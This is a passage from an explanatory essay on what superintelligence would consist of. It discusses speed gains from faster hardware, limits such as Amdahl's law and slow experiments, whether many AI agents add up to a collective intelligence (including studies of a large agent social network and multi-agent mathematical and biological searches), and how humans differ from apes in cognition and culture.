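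That conclusion is too strong for such a small experiment. *Faster equals smarter?*, a conference abstract by the same team, gave effect sizes (ω², roughly the share of variation explained) of 0.08 for reaction time, 0.12 for the P3 and 0.05 for intelligence scores, with a p-value of 0.078 for the last. The effect on intelligence was uncertain, but not clearly smaller than the effect on reaction time. Other evidence against a simple causal link comes from findings, cited by Schirner and colleagues, that people who practise speed tasks do not improve on tasks they have not practised. Mashburn et al. (2023) reviewed both explanations and judged attention control to be more fundamental than speed.

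The differences in speed between people are also tiny compared with the ones Vinge imagined. Nobody has tested a person at twice normal human speed, let alone a million times. Among Der and Deary's 30-year-olds, the average four-choice reaction time was 539 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 72, so someone one standard deviation faster than average took about 13% less time.

### When speed counts

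A faster mind achieves more at a task, and is in that sense more intelligent, if its slower copy would do better with more time but cannot have it. The first condition excludes the fast dog, which would never learn algebra, and the pollster with a 2% response rate, who needs information more than time to think. The second condition excludes the chess players whose whole world speeds up, because both opponents gain the same amount of time. It also excludes Hutter's two programs, unless someone sets a deadline that only the faster one can meet.

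A human lifespan is a deadline too. Suppose a problem would take one person 300 years of thought. A copy of that person running 1,000 times as fast would solve it in less than four months. The copy would have thought in an ordinary human way for 300 years by its own clock, but everyone else would see it solve a problem that no individual could.

A mind that differs from a human one only in speed would not be AI+ on Chalmers's stipulation. But Vinge predicted a change in human history, which people experience in calendar years, so calendar time seems the right measure for his purposes. Measured that way, weak superhumanity could easily look like strong superhumanity. One could tell them apart by giving people as much thinking time as the machine had and seeing whether they reach the same answers, but this is practical only when that time is hours or months, not 300 years.

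## How much could a human-level mind achieve by running faster?

Vinge's prisoner thinks a million times faster than the people outside. Writers on superintelligence usually base such figures on the fact that electronic parts work millions of times faster than the parts of a brain.

### Neurons and transistors

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the usual figures from Bostrom's 2014 book. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a 2 GHz processor runs through two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 120 metres per second or less, while electronic processors can exchange signals at the speed of light, about 2.5 million times faster.

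Faster signals also allow a larger mind. If a signal has to cross the system and return within 10 milliseconds, the parts of a brain can be at most 60 centimetres apart, while the parts of an electronic system can be up to 1,500 kilometres apart. Bostrom compares the size of such a machine to that of a dwarf planet.

A mind made of parts that are ten million times faster would not necessarily think ten million times faster. Bostrom notes that the brain can take little more than a hundred sequential steps a second, but nearly 100 billion neurons can work on each step at once. A single processor has to do that work piece by piece. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons (Zheng and Meister, 2024, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*). Suppose each synapse passes on one signal a second, and a 2 GHz processor needs one tick to imitate each signal. The processor then takes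 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours, to imitate one second of brain activity. Keeping up with the brain would take 50,000 such processors, and running a million times faster would take 50 billion. AI chips do thousands of calculations per tick, so far fewer would be enough, but a million-fold speed-up still takes a million times as much computing per second.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares brains and computers by how quickly they move information between their parts. It estimates that signals in the brain cross 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ connections per second, up to about ten times the rate of supercomputers at the time. Although the parts of those supercomputers were far faster than the brain's, their total rate was no higher.

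*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, allows for this kind of inefficiency by supposing that one neural step takes a thousand transistor operations. Since transistors switch billions of times a second and neurons fire a hundred times a second, the remaining speed-up is at least 10,000. That figure still assumes enough hardware to run all the neurons in parallel. The speed-up would also vary with the task, and should be largest for long chains of steps that must be done in order, because the brain is worst at those.

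### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister tried to measure the speed of human thought from behaviour. They used bits; one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist handles about 10 bits per second.

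Slow fingers do not seem to be the reason people process information so slowly. In blindfolded speedcubing, people study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. A record holder spent about 5.5 seconds studying a cube that could have been in any of 2⁶⁵ positions, taking in about 12 bits per second before making a move. The record for memorising a shuffled deck of cards is equivalent to 18 bits per second. The rate for reading is higher, at 28 to 45 bits per second, but the senses deliver about a billion. Zheng and Meister expect machines to think at thousands of bits per second, and advise people to stay off roads built for such machines.

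The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit holds for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they think accounts for most of the information a person processes. Xie and Alanwar (2026) report this objection in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* and use the figure only for language, reading and deliberate choice. Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University (2025).

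Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that the calculation counts only choices that change the result of a task. A typist who hits a key harder adds no information, because the text stays the same. Jiang thinks people might have a faster inner stream of plans and ideas that never shows in their behaviour, and that only experiments can settle this. Zheng and Meister think the feeling of a much richer inner life is an illusion. They argue that because we could do any one of about a thousand things in the next second, we feel as if we could do them all at once.

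A more basic problem with measuring thought in bits per second is that this counts only the results, not the work behind them. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then picks one of 32 possible moves has produced 5 bits, or less than 0.01 bits per second. A mathematician who spends a year finding out whether a conjecture is true has produced one bit. The figure of 10 bits per second is therefore a poor guide to how much computing a good idea takes, though a better one to how quickly people can take in a fast machine's output and reply.

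### A thesis in an afternoon

Bostrom's example of a speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation, a program that imitates a particular person's brain closely enough to think as that person does. *On the potential of superfast minds*, by the blogger Milan, quotes Bostrom's estimate that an emulation running 10,000 times as fast as a brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed of a brain, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

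The arithmetic is roughly right. People read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, so an 80,000-word book takes them 5.6 hours. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation would read it in two seconds. It would finish a thesis that takes a person four years, at 2,000 working hours a year, in 48 minutes, well within an afternoon. At a million times human speed, an eight-hour working day would give the emulation 913 years, a little short of a millennium. But it would not need sleep or holidays, and a person working 2,000 hours a year would need 4,000 years to work as many hours.

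Bostrom also writes that, at 10,000 times human speed, the emulation could watch a friend's dropped teacup fall for "several hours". A one-metre fall would in fact last about 75 minutes for the emulation, and the cup would have to fall nearly six metres to take three hours.

| Event | Time on an ordinary clock | Time for a mind 10,000 times as fast | Time for a mind a million times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
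| A signal travels to the other side of the Earth and back at the speed of light | 0.13 seconds | 22 minutes | 37 hours |
| A cup falls one metre | 0.45 seconds | 75 minutes | 5 days |
| A person answers a question | 10 seconds | 28 hours | 116 days |
| Bacteria grow overnight | 12 hours | 14 years | 1,400 years |
| A medical trial follows its patients | 5 years | 50,000 years | 5 million years |

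A thesis written in an afternoon would therefore have to be in a field like pure mathematics, which doesn't depend on slow experiments. A microbiology thesis that needs a hundred overnight cultures, each designed after the last one has grown, takes at least a hundred days however fast the student thinks. *Superintelligence 5* mentions that a fast mind might cope with a slow world by being very small or by living in a virtual one. That would make the waiting less boring, but it wouldn't make real bacteria grow faster.

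### The four-year series

In Yudkowsky's version of the speed explosion, computing speed doubles after every two years of the designers' own time, so on an ordinary clock each doubling takes half as long as the last. The total time in years is

S = 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …

Halving every term gives 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which is the same series without its first term. So S/2 = S − 2, and S is 4 years.

The economist Robin Hanson (1996) objected on a mailing list that computing power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had given no reason why it should double every two subjective years. Two years later, in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) agreed that the scenario was not plausible as it stood. He accepted that nothing justified endless doublings, or the assumption that AI designers would have exactly the abilities of human ones. He had meant the scenario to illustrate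 positive feedback, and thought it pessimistic in one way, because it left out any gain in intelligence.

The series also assumes that every part of the two years speeds up with the designers. If any part takes a fixed time, however short, the speed never becomes infinite. Suppose that 18 months are design work, and that building and testing the new chips takes six months at any speed of thought. The doublings then take 2 years, 15 months, 10½ months and so on, but never less than six months. After four years, the computers have not quite finished their third doubling, so they are less than eight times as fast as at the start, instead of infinitely fast. From then on, their speed grows roughly exponentially, doubling about every six months.

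Without such a delay, the doublings would continue until they reached a physical limit. Light travels 15 centimetres in one tick of a 2 GHz clock. After 30 doublings, it travels about 0.14 nanometres per tick, roughly the width of an atom, and a computer whose signals travel no further than that in a tick can do little. On the four-year schedule, the thirtieth doubling comes only about a tenth of a second before the end. Heat would surely stop the designers earlier. But Chalmers argues that human thought is unlikely to be close to the physical limits, so speed could still rise far beyond the human level.

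Recent history is a better reason for doubt. Chip makers mostly stopped raising clock speeds in the mid-2000s. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, but most of the recent growth comes from running more calculations in parallel. This means the same money can run more artificial researchers, but not necessarily faster ones.

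Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had in fact argued from numbers. Chalmers credits him with the speed explosion, but his researchers do not speed up. They multiply as computing gets cheaper:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here *c* is the size of the computer science community, including both people and machines, *x* is the computing power a dollar buys, and R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers. Both *c* and *x* start at 1. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff set A at 0.173 so that a community of constant size 1 would double *x* every four years, the rate he assumed for 1985.

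In the two equations, cheaper computing makes the community grow faster, and a larger community makes computing costs fall faster. Together, the equations make *c* infinite after about 4½ years if R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1, and 21½ years if R is 0.01. Spending a hundredth as much therefore makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff warned that an infinity in science usually means that the equations have stopped being valid, and that his depend on computing costs continuing to fall exponentially. He still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years.

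His version demands less of the hardware, but it requires work that can be divided among many researchers. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person who ran ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would be only a little quicker than one.

### Steps that take as long as ever

The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the part of a job that does not speed up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

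1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Speeding up one stage of a project can save at most the time that stage took, a limit engineers call Amdahl's law. If a project needs nine years of thinking and then one year of laboratory work, a mind that is a million times as fast does the thinking in less than five minutes, but the project still takes a year.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | 1,000 times | A million times | Infinitely fast |
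|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 | 1,000 |

Each number is how many times faster the whole project becomes. When thinking is 90% of the work, speeding it up from a thousand to a million times human speed makes the project almost no faster. Whether thinking makes up 90% or 99% of the work matters far more.

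Bostrom (2009), in a short essay also called *Superintelligence*, wrote that human brain power is arguably the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilisation. If that means thinking takes up 90% of the time between one advance and the next, infinitely fast thought would make progress ten times as fast, producing a century of advances in ten years. That would be an enormous change, though far smaller than the millennium in a working day, and brain power would no longer be the limiting factor.

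Waiting for other people is often the slowest step. A person reading 238 words a minute needs about seven hours to read a 100,000-word report. An official who has to approve a reactor design will take about as long to read it whether the engineers wrote it in a year or a minute.

However, a fast mind can change the shares in Amdahl's law by spending what would be years of human thought on choosing each experiment. If the year of laboratory work consists of ten experiments in a row and better planning reduces them to three, the project takes less than four months, and the gain rises from 10-fold to 33-fold. A fast mind could also run experiments in parallel that people would have run in sequence, or replace some of them with simulations. None of this shortens a trial that measures five-year survival. The limit probably varies widely between fields, from almost none in pure mathematics to severe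 in medicine.

### Current models and software

Language models already write faster than people, though nowhere near 10,000 times as fast. They produce text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. *Claude Fable 5.1*, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, reports a speed of 62.2 tokens a second for that model, which Anthropic released in September 2026. This is about 2,800 words a minute, 23 times the speed of Zheng and Meister's typist and 12 times the speed of a reader. By Zheng and Meister's method of counting, it is about 230 bits per second. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens a second and has a fast mode at about 2.5 times its standard speed.

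Users wait longer for an answer than writing speed suggests, because these models write out their reasoning first. In another comparison by Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 took about 300 seconds to begin its answer and then finished it in under eight seconds. If it reasoned at its usual writing speed, it produced about 14,000 words in those five minutes, which would take the typist nearly two hours. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 began its answer after 10 seconds.

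Software is a good place to look for the effects of this speed, because so much of the work happens inside computers. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), by the programmer Jarred Sumner, describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the port took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. A person typing 120 words a minute would need 13 working weeks just to type that much code, at seven words a line.

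Porting software suits a fast machine unusually well. The old program already defines what the new one must do, so nobody needs to ask customers what they want, and a computer can check much of the result by running both programs and comparing their outputs. If a human team would have needed a year, the project went 33 times as fast, and by Amdahl's law at least 97% of the work must have been work that could be sped up.

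Ordinary software development has gained much less. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Releases would rise by 30% if coding were about 36% of the work behind a release and AI made it 2.8 times as fast, while everything else took as long as before and each release needed the same amount of code. On those assumptions, even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56%.

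This estimate is rough because the 180% is the top of a range, and programmers who can produce code easily may write more of it for each release or start projects they never finish. The 36% would also change if AI took over more of the testing and reviewing. But downloads did not rise to match the extra coding either, and faster programming does not give people more time to try new software.

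## Do many human-level minds add up to a greater intelligence?

One can run many minds side by side instead of running one mind faster. In 1998, Bostrom refused to count companies and the scientific community as superintelligences, but he explicitly allowed "an ensemble of networked computers", so he was not objecting to minds with many parts.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* allows for collective superintelligence, but today's companies still do not qualify. In 1998 he excluded them partly because they are not intellects, whereas under the 2014 definition they fall short only because they do not perform well enough.

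Bostrom's complaint that nobody can converse with the scientific community points to a real weakness of groups. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from the American retail chain Target. An employee can stop the thief as quickly as anyone could, but the company adds no extra thought at that moment. It can only think beforehand, perhaps over months, when it decides where to put staff and what they should do.

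### What turns a crowd into one intellect

If a thousand people each read eighty words of a detective novel, they could finish it in twenty seconds, but none of them would know who the murderer was, because solving the mystery requires someone to bring the clues together. A group therefore needs tasks that it can split into parts, and a way to combine the results that does not take more time than the splitting saved.

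Communication becomes harder as a group grows. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten people and about 50 million for 10,000. Large organisations avoid most direct conversations between pairs by having managers. If each manager supervises ten people, 10,000 workers need four levels of managers, and a fact may have to pass through eight conversations to get from one worker to another, with some information possibly lost in each.

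The members also need common goals and a common memory. Employees have their own careers, and they take much of what they know with them when they leave.

Even honest people with the same goal can form a group that contradicts itself. Suppose a board of three will build a factory only if there is enough demand and the site is safe.

| | Is there enough demand? | Is the site safe? | Should we build? |
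|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The board can avoid this inconsistency by voting only on the conditions and drawing the conclusion from the result, but then it builds a factory that two of its three members oppose. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use such puzzles to argue that a group can be an agent with views of its own. Genewein and colleagues draw on their work to suggest that AI systems might form such "group agents", for example as fully automated companies.

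### More minds of the same ability

Hutter considered a society of software minds that uses all its extra computing power to add members. Each member's computing power stays the same, so individual intelligence stays bounded even if the members' algorithms improve. The society would still produce more inventions per year. Its intelligence as a single "super-organism" might explode, but Hutter saw no guarantee of this. Ant colonies seem more intelligent than ants, but it is not obvious that colonies would keep getting more intelligent as they grew. He also saw no clear tendency for decisions to improve when more people take part.

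An eighteenth-century result by the Marquis de Condorcet helps explain why. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, each has a 60% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 2% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is no more accurate than a single voter. Voting can strengthen an ability that the members already have, but if they are usually wrong, it can make the group wrong even more often than its members.

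A February 2026 article in The Conversation objects to comparing AI with a single person. It argues that human intelligence is collective, because every scientist relies on a shared language, methods passed down over generations, and colleagues who check the results. Beating one person at an exam would then be weak evidence that an AI had surpassed human intelligence. This is a good argument for a standard like Genewein and colleagues', which compares an ASI with large groups of experts.

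The article goes further and calls the comparison a "category error", on the grounds that AI systems process information in isolation and there is no evidence that they can take part in collective thinking. This reasoning is now outdated, since language models learn from text that billions of people collectively produced, and by September 2026 thousands of AI agents were exchanging messages about a single mathematical problem.

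### Human groups and the returns to more researchers

In 2010 the psychologist Anita Woolley and colleagues tested whether groups have something like *g*, the general factor in individual test scores. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others, and in the first of the two studies a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation. This factor correlated only weakly with the average and the highest intelligence of a group's members (0.15 and 0.19). Groups scored higher on it when their members were good at reading emotions and shared the talking more evenly.

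Other researchers have disagreed. In 2017 Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies with 312 people, in which individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. In 2021 a team that included Woolley pooled 22 studies with 1,356 groups, again found a strong collective factor, and concluded that how a group works together matters more than how skilled its members are.

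Whoever is right, these studies mostly compare groups with other groups. A group can outperform other groups and still do worse than its cleverest member would have done alone. The groups were also tiny, so the results are weak evidence about what happens when thousands of people work on one problem.

For large numbers, the best evidence comes from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues split the growth rate of productivity into two factors:

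growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

In the United States, the effective number of researchers has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Growth is therefore a little over half (23/41) of its former rate.

The extra researchers may still have contributed to progress. Bloom and colleagues compared different periods, in which researchers faced different problems, rather than large and small groups working on the same problem. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* very much doubted that progress would stay the same if science shrank back to its size in the 1700s.

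The commenters gave two main explanations for the decline, which have different consequences for adding many minds at once. One is that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. A physicist who works on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, described how each publishable experiment had to be much harder than the last. If this explanation is right, more researchers would still reach the hard discoveries sooner.

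The other explanation is that scientists cannot keep up with one another. Twice as many researchers in a field write twice as many papers, but each of them can read no more than before, and they mostly read the papers that others already cite. Much of the additional work goes unnoticed. The commenter who argued this had counted significant advances per scientist and found a fall of three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. His count probably exaggerates the fall, because people who list great discoveries tend to name a similar number for each period, regardless of how many were made. But if he is partly right, adding a thousand researchers would achieve little unless somebody could read their work.

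### Two million agents on a social network

Software agents can read faster than people but do not necessarily read one another's work. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied MoltBook, a social network where more than two million AI agents post and comment. They define collective intelligence as a result better than the group's best member could achieve alone. To look for it, they posted tasks from accounts that resembled those of ordinary agents and did not intervene in the discussions that followed.

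The hardest task used 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. The second task used school arithmetic, with the necessary facts scattered across comments by different accounts. The easiest task only required agents to read the last number in a thread and post the next one.

| Task | Posts | Posts with a reply from other agents | Correct replies |
|---|---|---|---|
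| Expert questions | 2,158 | 35 | Found on 4 posts |
| Arithmetic with scattered facts | 103 | 10 | 11 of 17 |
| Counting | 50 | 15 | 6 of 17 |

Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% of the expert questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%, while MoltBook produced a correct comment on 0.19% of posts. Nearly all of this gap arises because most questions on MoltBook received no comments. On the 35 questions that did, MoltBook got 4 right, GPT-5.2 got 5 and Claude got 7, but the sample is too small to rank them. About three quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant.

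Li and colleagues also checked whether the discussions contained useful hints. They removed comments that gave an answer and showed the rest to nine models. Three models improved, one stayed the same and five got worse. The largest gain was three questions out of 35. GPT-5.2 gained two, but without hints it had scored 5 in one run and 3 in another, so its gain may well be due to chance.

The arithmetic task is the most informative. Of the 12 replies that attempted an answer, 11 were correct, so the agents could combine facts from several sources when they tried, but they seldom tried. Nobody had told them to answer strangers' questions, and people on a social network would probably ignore most exam questions too. Li and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not produce collective intelligence. Their results provide little evidence about agents that somebody has organised to work on a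 common problem.

### What changes when minds can be copied

Software minds could avoid several problems that hold back human groups. A company that needs 1,000 tax lawyers has to find people who have each studied for years. With software, it could train one specialist, copy it 1,000 times with everything it has learned, and stop the copies when the work is done. The copies could have the same goals. Genewein and colleagues note that copies with the same design could also pool what they learn by averaging the changes that learning makes to each. A chief executive that ran as software might talk to every employee directly, so the organisation would need fewer layers of managers.

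Copying also removes the differences between members that help human groups. Genewein and colleagues think that human groups gain mainly by working in parallel and by having members with different specialities. Copies can work in parallel, but in today's groups of AI agents the specialisation is often superficial, because the "biologist" and the "statistician" are the same model with different instructions. If the model makes a mistake on a problem, its copies are likely to make the same one, and then a vote among them won't help. It is still unclear whether a uniform group can gain much from working together.

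If current trends continue for ten years, there could be more copies of each AI system running today than there are people. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year, investment in hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of the same computing power. The product is 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply "effective compute" by 10¹⁰, or ten billion.

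The investment trend surely cannot last ten years. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would multiply spending by about 9,500 over that period. Starting from $100 billion a year, spending would reach $950 trillion, around eight times the world economy's current annual output. Genewein and colleagues therefore also give a figure that assumes no growth in investment. If the cost of running a fixed task falls to a quarter of its previous level each year, the same money buys about a million times as much after ten years. The actual number of copies could be much lower, because developers may use the extra computing power for larger models or for research.

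If discoveries keep getting harder, a million times as many researchers would not make progress a million times as fast. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which is slow compared with a fourfold yearly fall in cost. But discoveries get harder as people make more of them, so a huge research force would use up the easy ones much sooner.

### The search for new enzymes

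In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that scientists asked Claude for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents spent 21 hours on the task, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent then noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial system behind the best-known gene-editing tools.

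The agents went through more than 200,000 sequences and used about 210 million tokens, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System*. A single agent writing 60 tokens a second, roughly the speed of Anthropic's public models, would need about 40 days to write that much, or less if the total includes text the agents only read. Anthropic estimated that such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

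Using many agents therefore saved time in this case. A database search is easy to divide, and any one agent could have spotted the pattern. The other 949 helped by looking elsewhere, because nobody knew in advance where the pattern would be.

It is less clear how much the search added to human knowledge. Laboratory tests confirmed that the repeats produce short pieces of RNA, but nobody knows what the system does. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic claimed only to have recognised the pattern beside the enzyme and acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme itself.

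Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years and had found its main parts more than a year earlier. They had not published, but had shared key findings with Claude while using it for their work. Mestre worried in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that Anthropic had used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them.

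No evidence has emerged that Mestre's work reached the agents. But if his account of the timing is right, a small human team had already found what the 950 agents found. The agents searched much faster but found nothing that people could not.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether these equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026, a group of about 10,000 AI agents proved that the equations do, even when the force acting on the fluid is smooth. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

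According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff divided the agents into groups whose members could communicate with each other. They asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The agents produced the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and another model took 17 more hours to put it into a form that a computer could check.

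The agents used about 130 billion tokens on the problem. At 60 tokens a second, one agent would need 69 years to write that much. A single agent that happened to choose the right approach at the start would have needed much less time, since many of the 10,000 must have worked on ideas that failed or tried to prove the opposite. But nobody knew which approach was right, and with enough agents OpenAI could try many at once.

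The agents also sent 2.7 million messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens, which is about 36,000 words, the length of a short novel. They evidently did most of their work separately, and people handled some of the coordination that Bostrom's collective superintelligence would have to do itself.

Numbers were only one factor. OpenAI used an unreleased model that it described as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and replaced it with a better version partway through. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the general strategy came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined an infinite series of well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down. The force this required was not smooth enough for the prize problem, so the missing step was to make it smooth.

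Two people, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, were also close behind. By 22 August they had used AI models to obtain a computer-checked proof for the Euler equations with an outside force. OpenAI started its effort after hearing rumours of their progress, and Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted their method. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method, but its Euler proof was entirely different. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the unpublished work, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

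To separate the effect of the number of agents from that of the better model, someone would have to give the same model the same problem with 100 agents, or with one. OpenAI's account includes no such comparison. Its executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), so few others could run the experiment now. But if costs fall fourfold a year, a run that costs $4 million today would cost about $1,000 in six years.

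## What would thinking better than a human, and not only faster, consist of?

OpenAI ran its Navier–Stokes agents in large numbers, but it also described their model as more capable than earlier ones, which is a different kind of advantage. Bostrom calls a mind with an enormous advantage in capability a quality superintelligence. He admitted in his 2014 book that the idea is hard to define precisely, because nobody has met a mind far above the best human ones. He therefore explained it by comparing humans with other animals, and most people with people who lack a particular ability.

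### Elephants and tunes

Elephants, dolphins and chimpanzees have no complex language, make only simple tools or none, and plan very little. Bostrom argued that a lack of speed or numbers does not fully explain these limits. Elephant and whale brains probably have more raw computing power than ours, and ants live in large, well-organised societies. He concluded that humans owe their achievements largely to specific features of their brains. A quality superintelligence would surpass us in intelligence by at least as much as we surpass elephants, dolphins and chimpanzees.

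The elephant is a weaker example than it seems because it has fewer neurons than a human in the cerebral cortex, the part of the brain most involved in reasoning. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted about 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times as many as in a human's, but nearly all of them were in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. The elephant's cortex had about 5.6 billion, while a human's has about 16 billion. A human brain is also about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's. Humans may think better partly because they have more of the same parts, rather than because the parts fit together differently.

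Bostrom's other comparison involves people with congenital amusia, who cannot hum or recognise simple tunes but are normal in most other ways. He inferred that recognising a tune takes specialised circuits as well as general brainpower. There may be equally useful circuits that no human has. A mind with them might do things that no person can, without needing more computing power than a brain. He thought that new faculties as useful as our capacity for complex language would make us superintelligent.

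Amusia shows that an otherwise normal mind can lack an ability, but it doesn't show that the abilities all humans lack are as important as language. Many may be closer in importance to an ear for music, which a physicist can do without. *Superintelligence 5* proposes listing talents that humans could have but don't, which would be a good way to find out how important they are.

In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, a later guide for the same reading group, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to a related step in Bostrom's reasoning. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small change in brains gave humans a spectacular gain in power. Davis replied that much larger changes earlier in evolution had no such effect. For example, an elephant has a far bigger and more complex brain than a mouse, but elephants have not built a civilisation. He asked whether a superintelligence might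 be to us as an elephant is to a mouse.

### Brains or culture?

An alternative to Bostrom's claim about human brains is that a single human may not be much cleverer than an ape, but humans learn so well from one another that their knowledge accumulates over generations.

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half, who could not yet read and had not started school. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others were social, such as copying someone's solution or working out what a person was trying to do. As Tomasello and Moll (2010) explain, if humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led by a similar margin on every kind of task.

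The children and the chimpanzees both succeeded on about 68% of the physical trials, and the orangutans on 59%. On the social trials, the children succeeded 74% of the time and the apes about 35%.

The primatologists Frans de Waal, Christophe Boesch and colleagues objected that the comparison was unfair, because only the children were tested by a member of their own species and had a parent with them. This could explain some of the social gap, but it makes the tie on the physical tasks more surprising, since the children presumably had the same advantages there. However, the children were toddlers, while many of the apes were much older. A human adult would easily beat a chimpanzee at counting. The experiment therefore measures the abilities humans start with, and does not separate the effects of later teaching from those of later brain growth.

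People can also lose abilities when they lose part of their culture, even though their brains stay the same. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their oldest and most knowledgeable members. The survivors could no longer make kayaks or bows and arrows, and their numbers fell. They had every reason to reinvent the kayak, but they went without it for about forty years, until other Inuit reached them in the 1860s and showed them how to make one.

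This complicates one of Bostrom's arguments. He argued that human abilities cannot all depend on a large society, because many are highly developed even in small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers. But *Superintelligence 5* points out that even an isolated band inherits what earlier generations learned, and Bostrom concedes this in a footnote.

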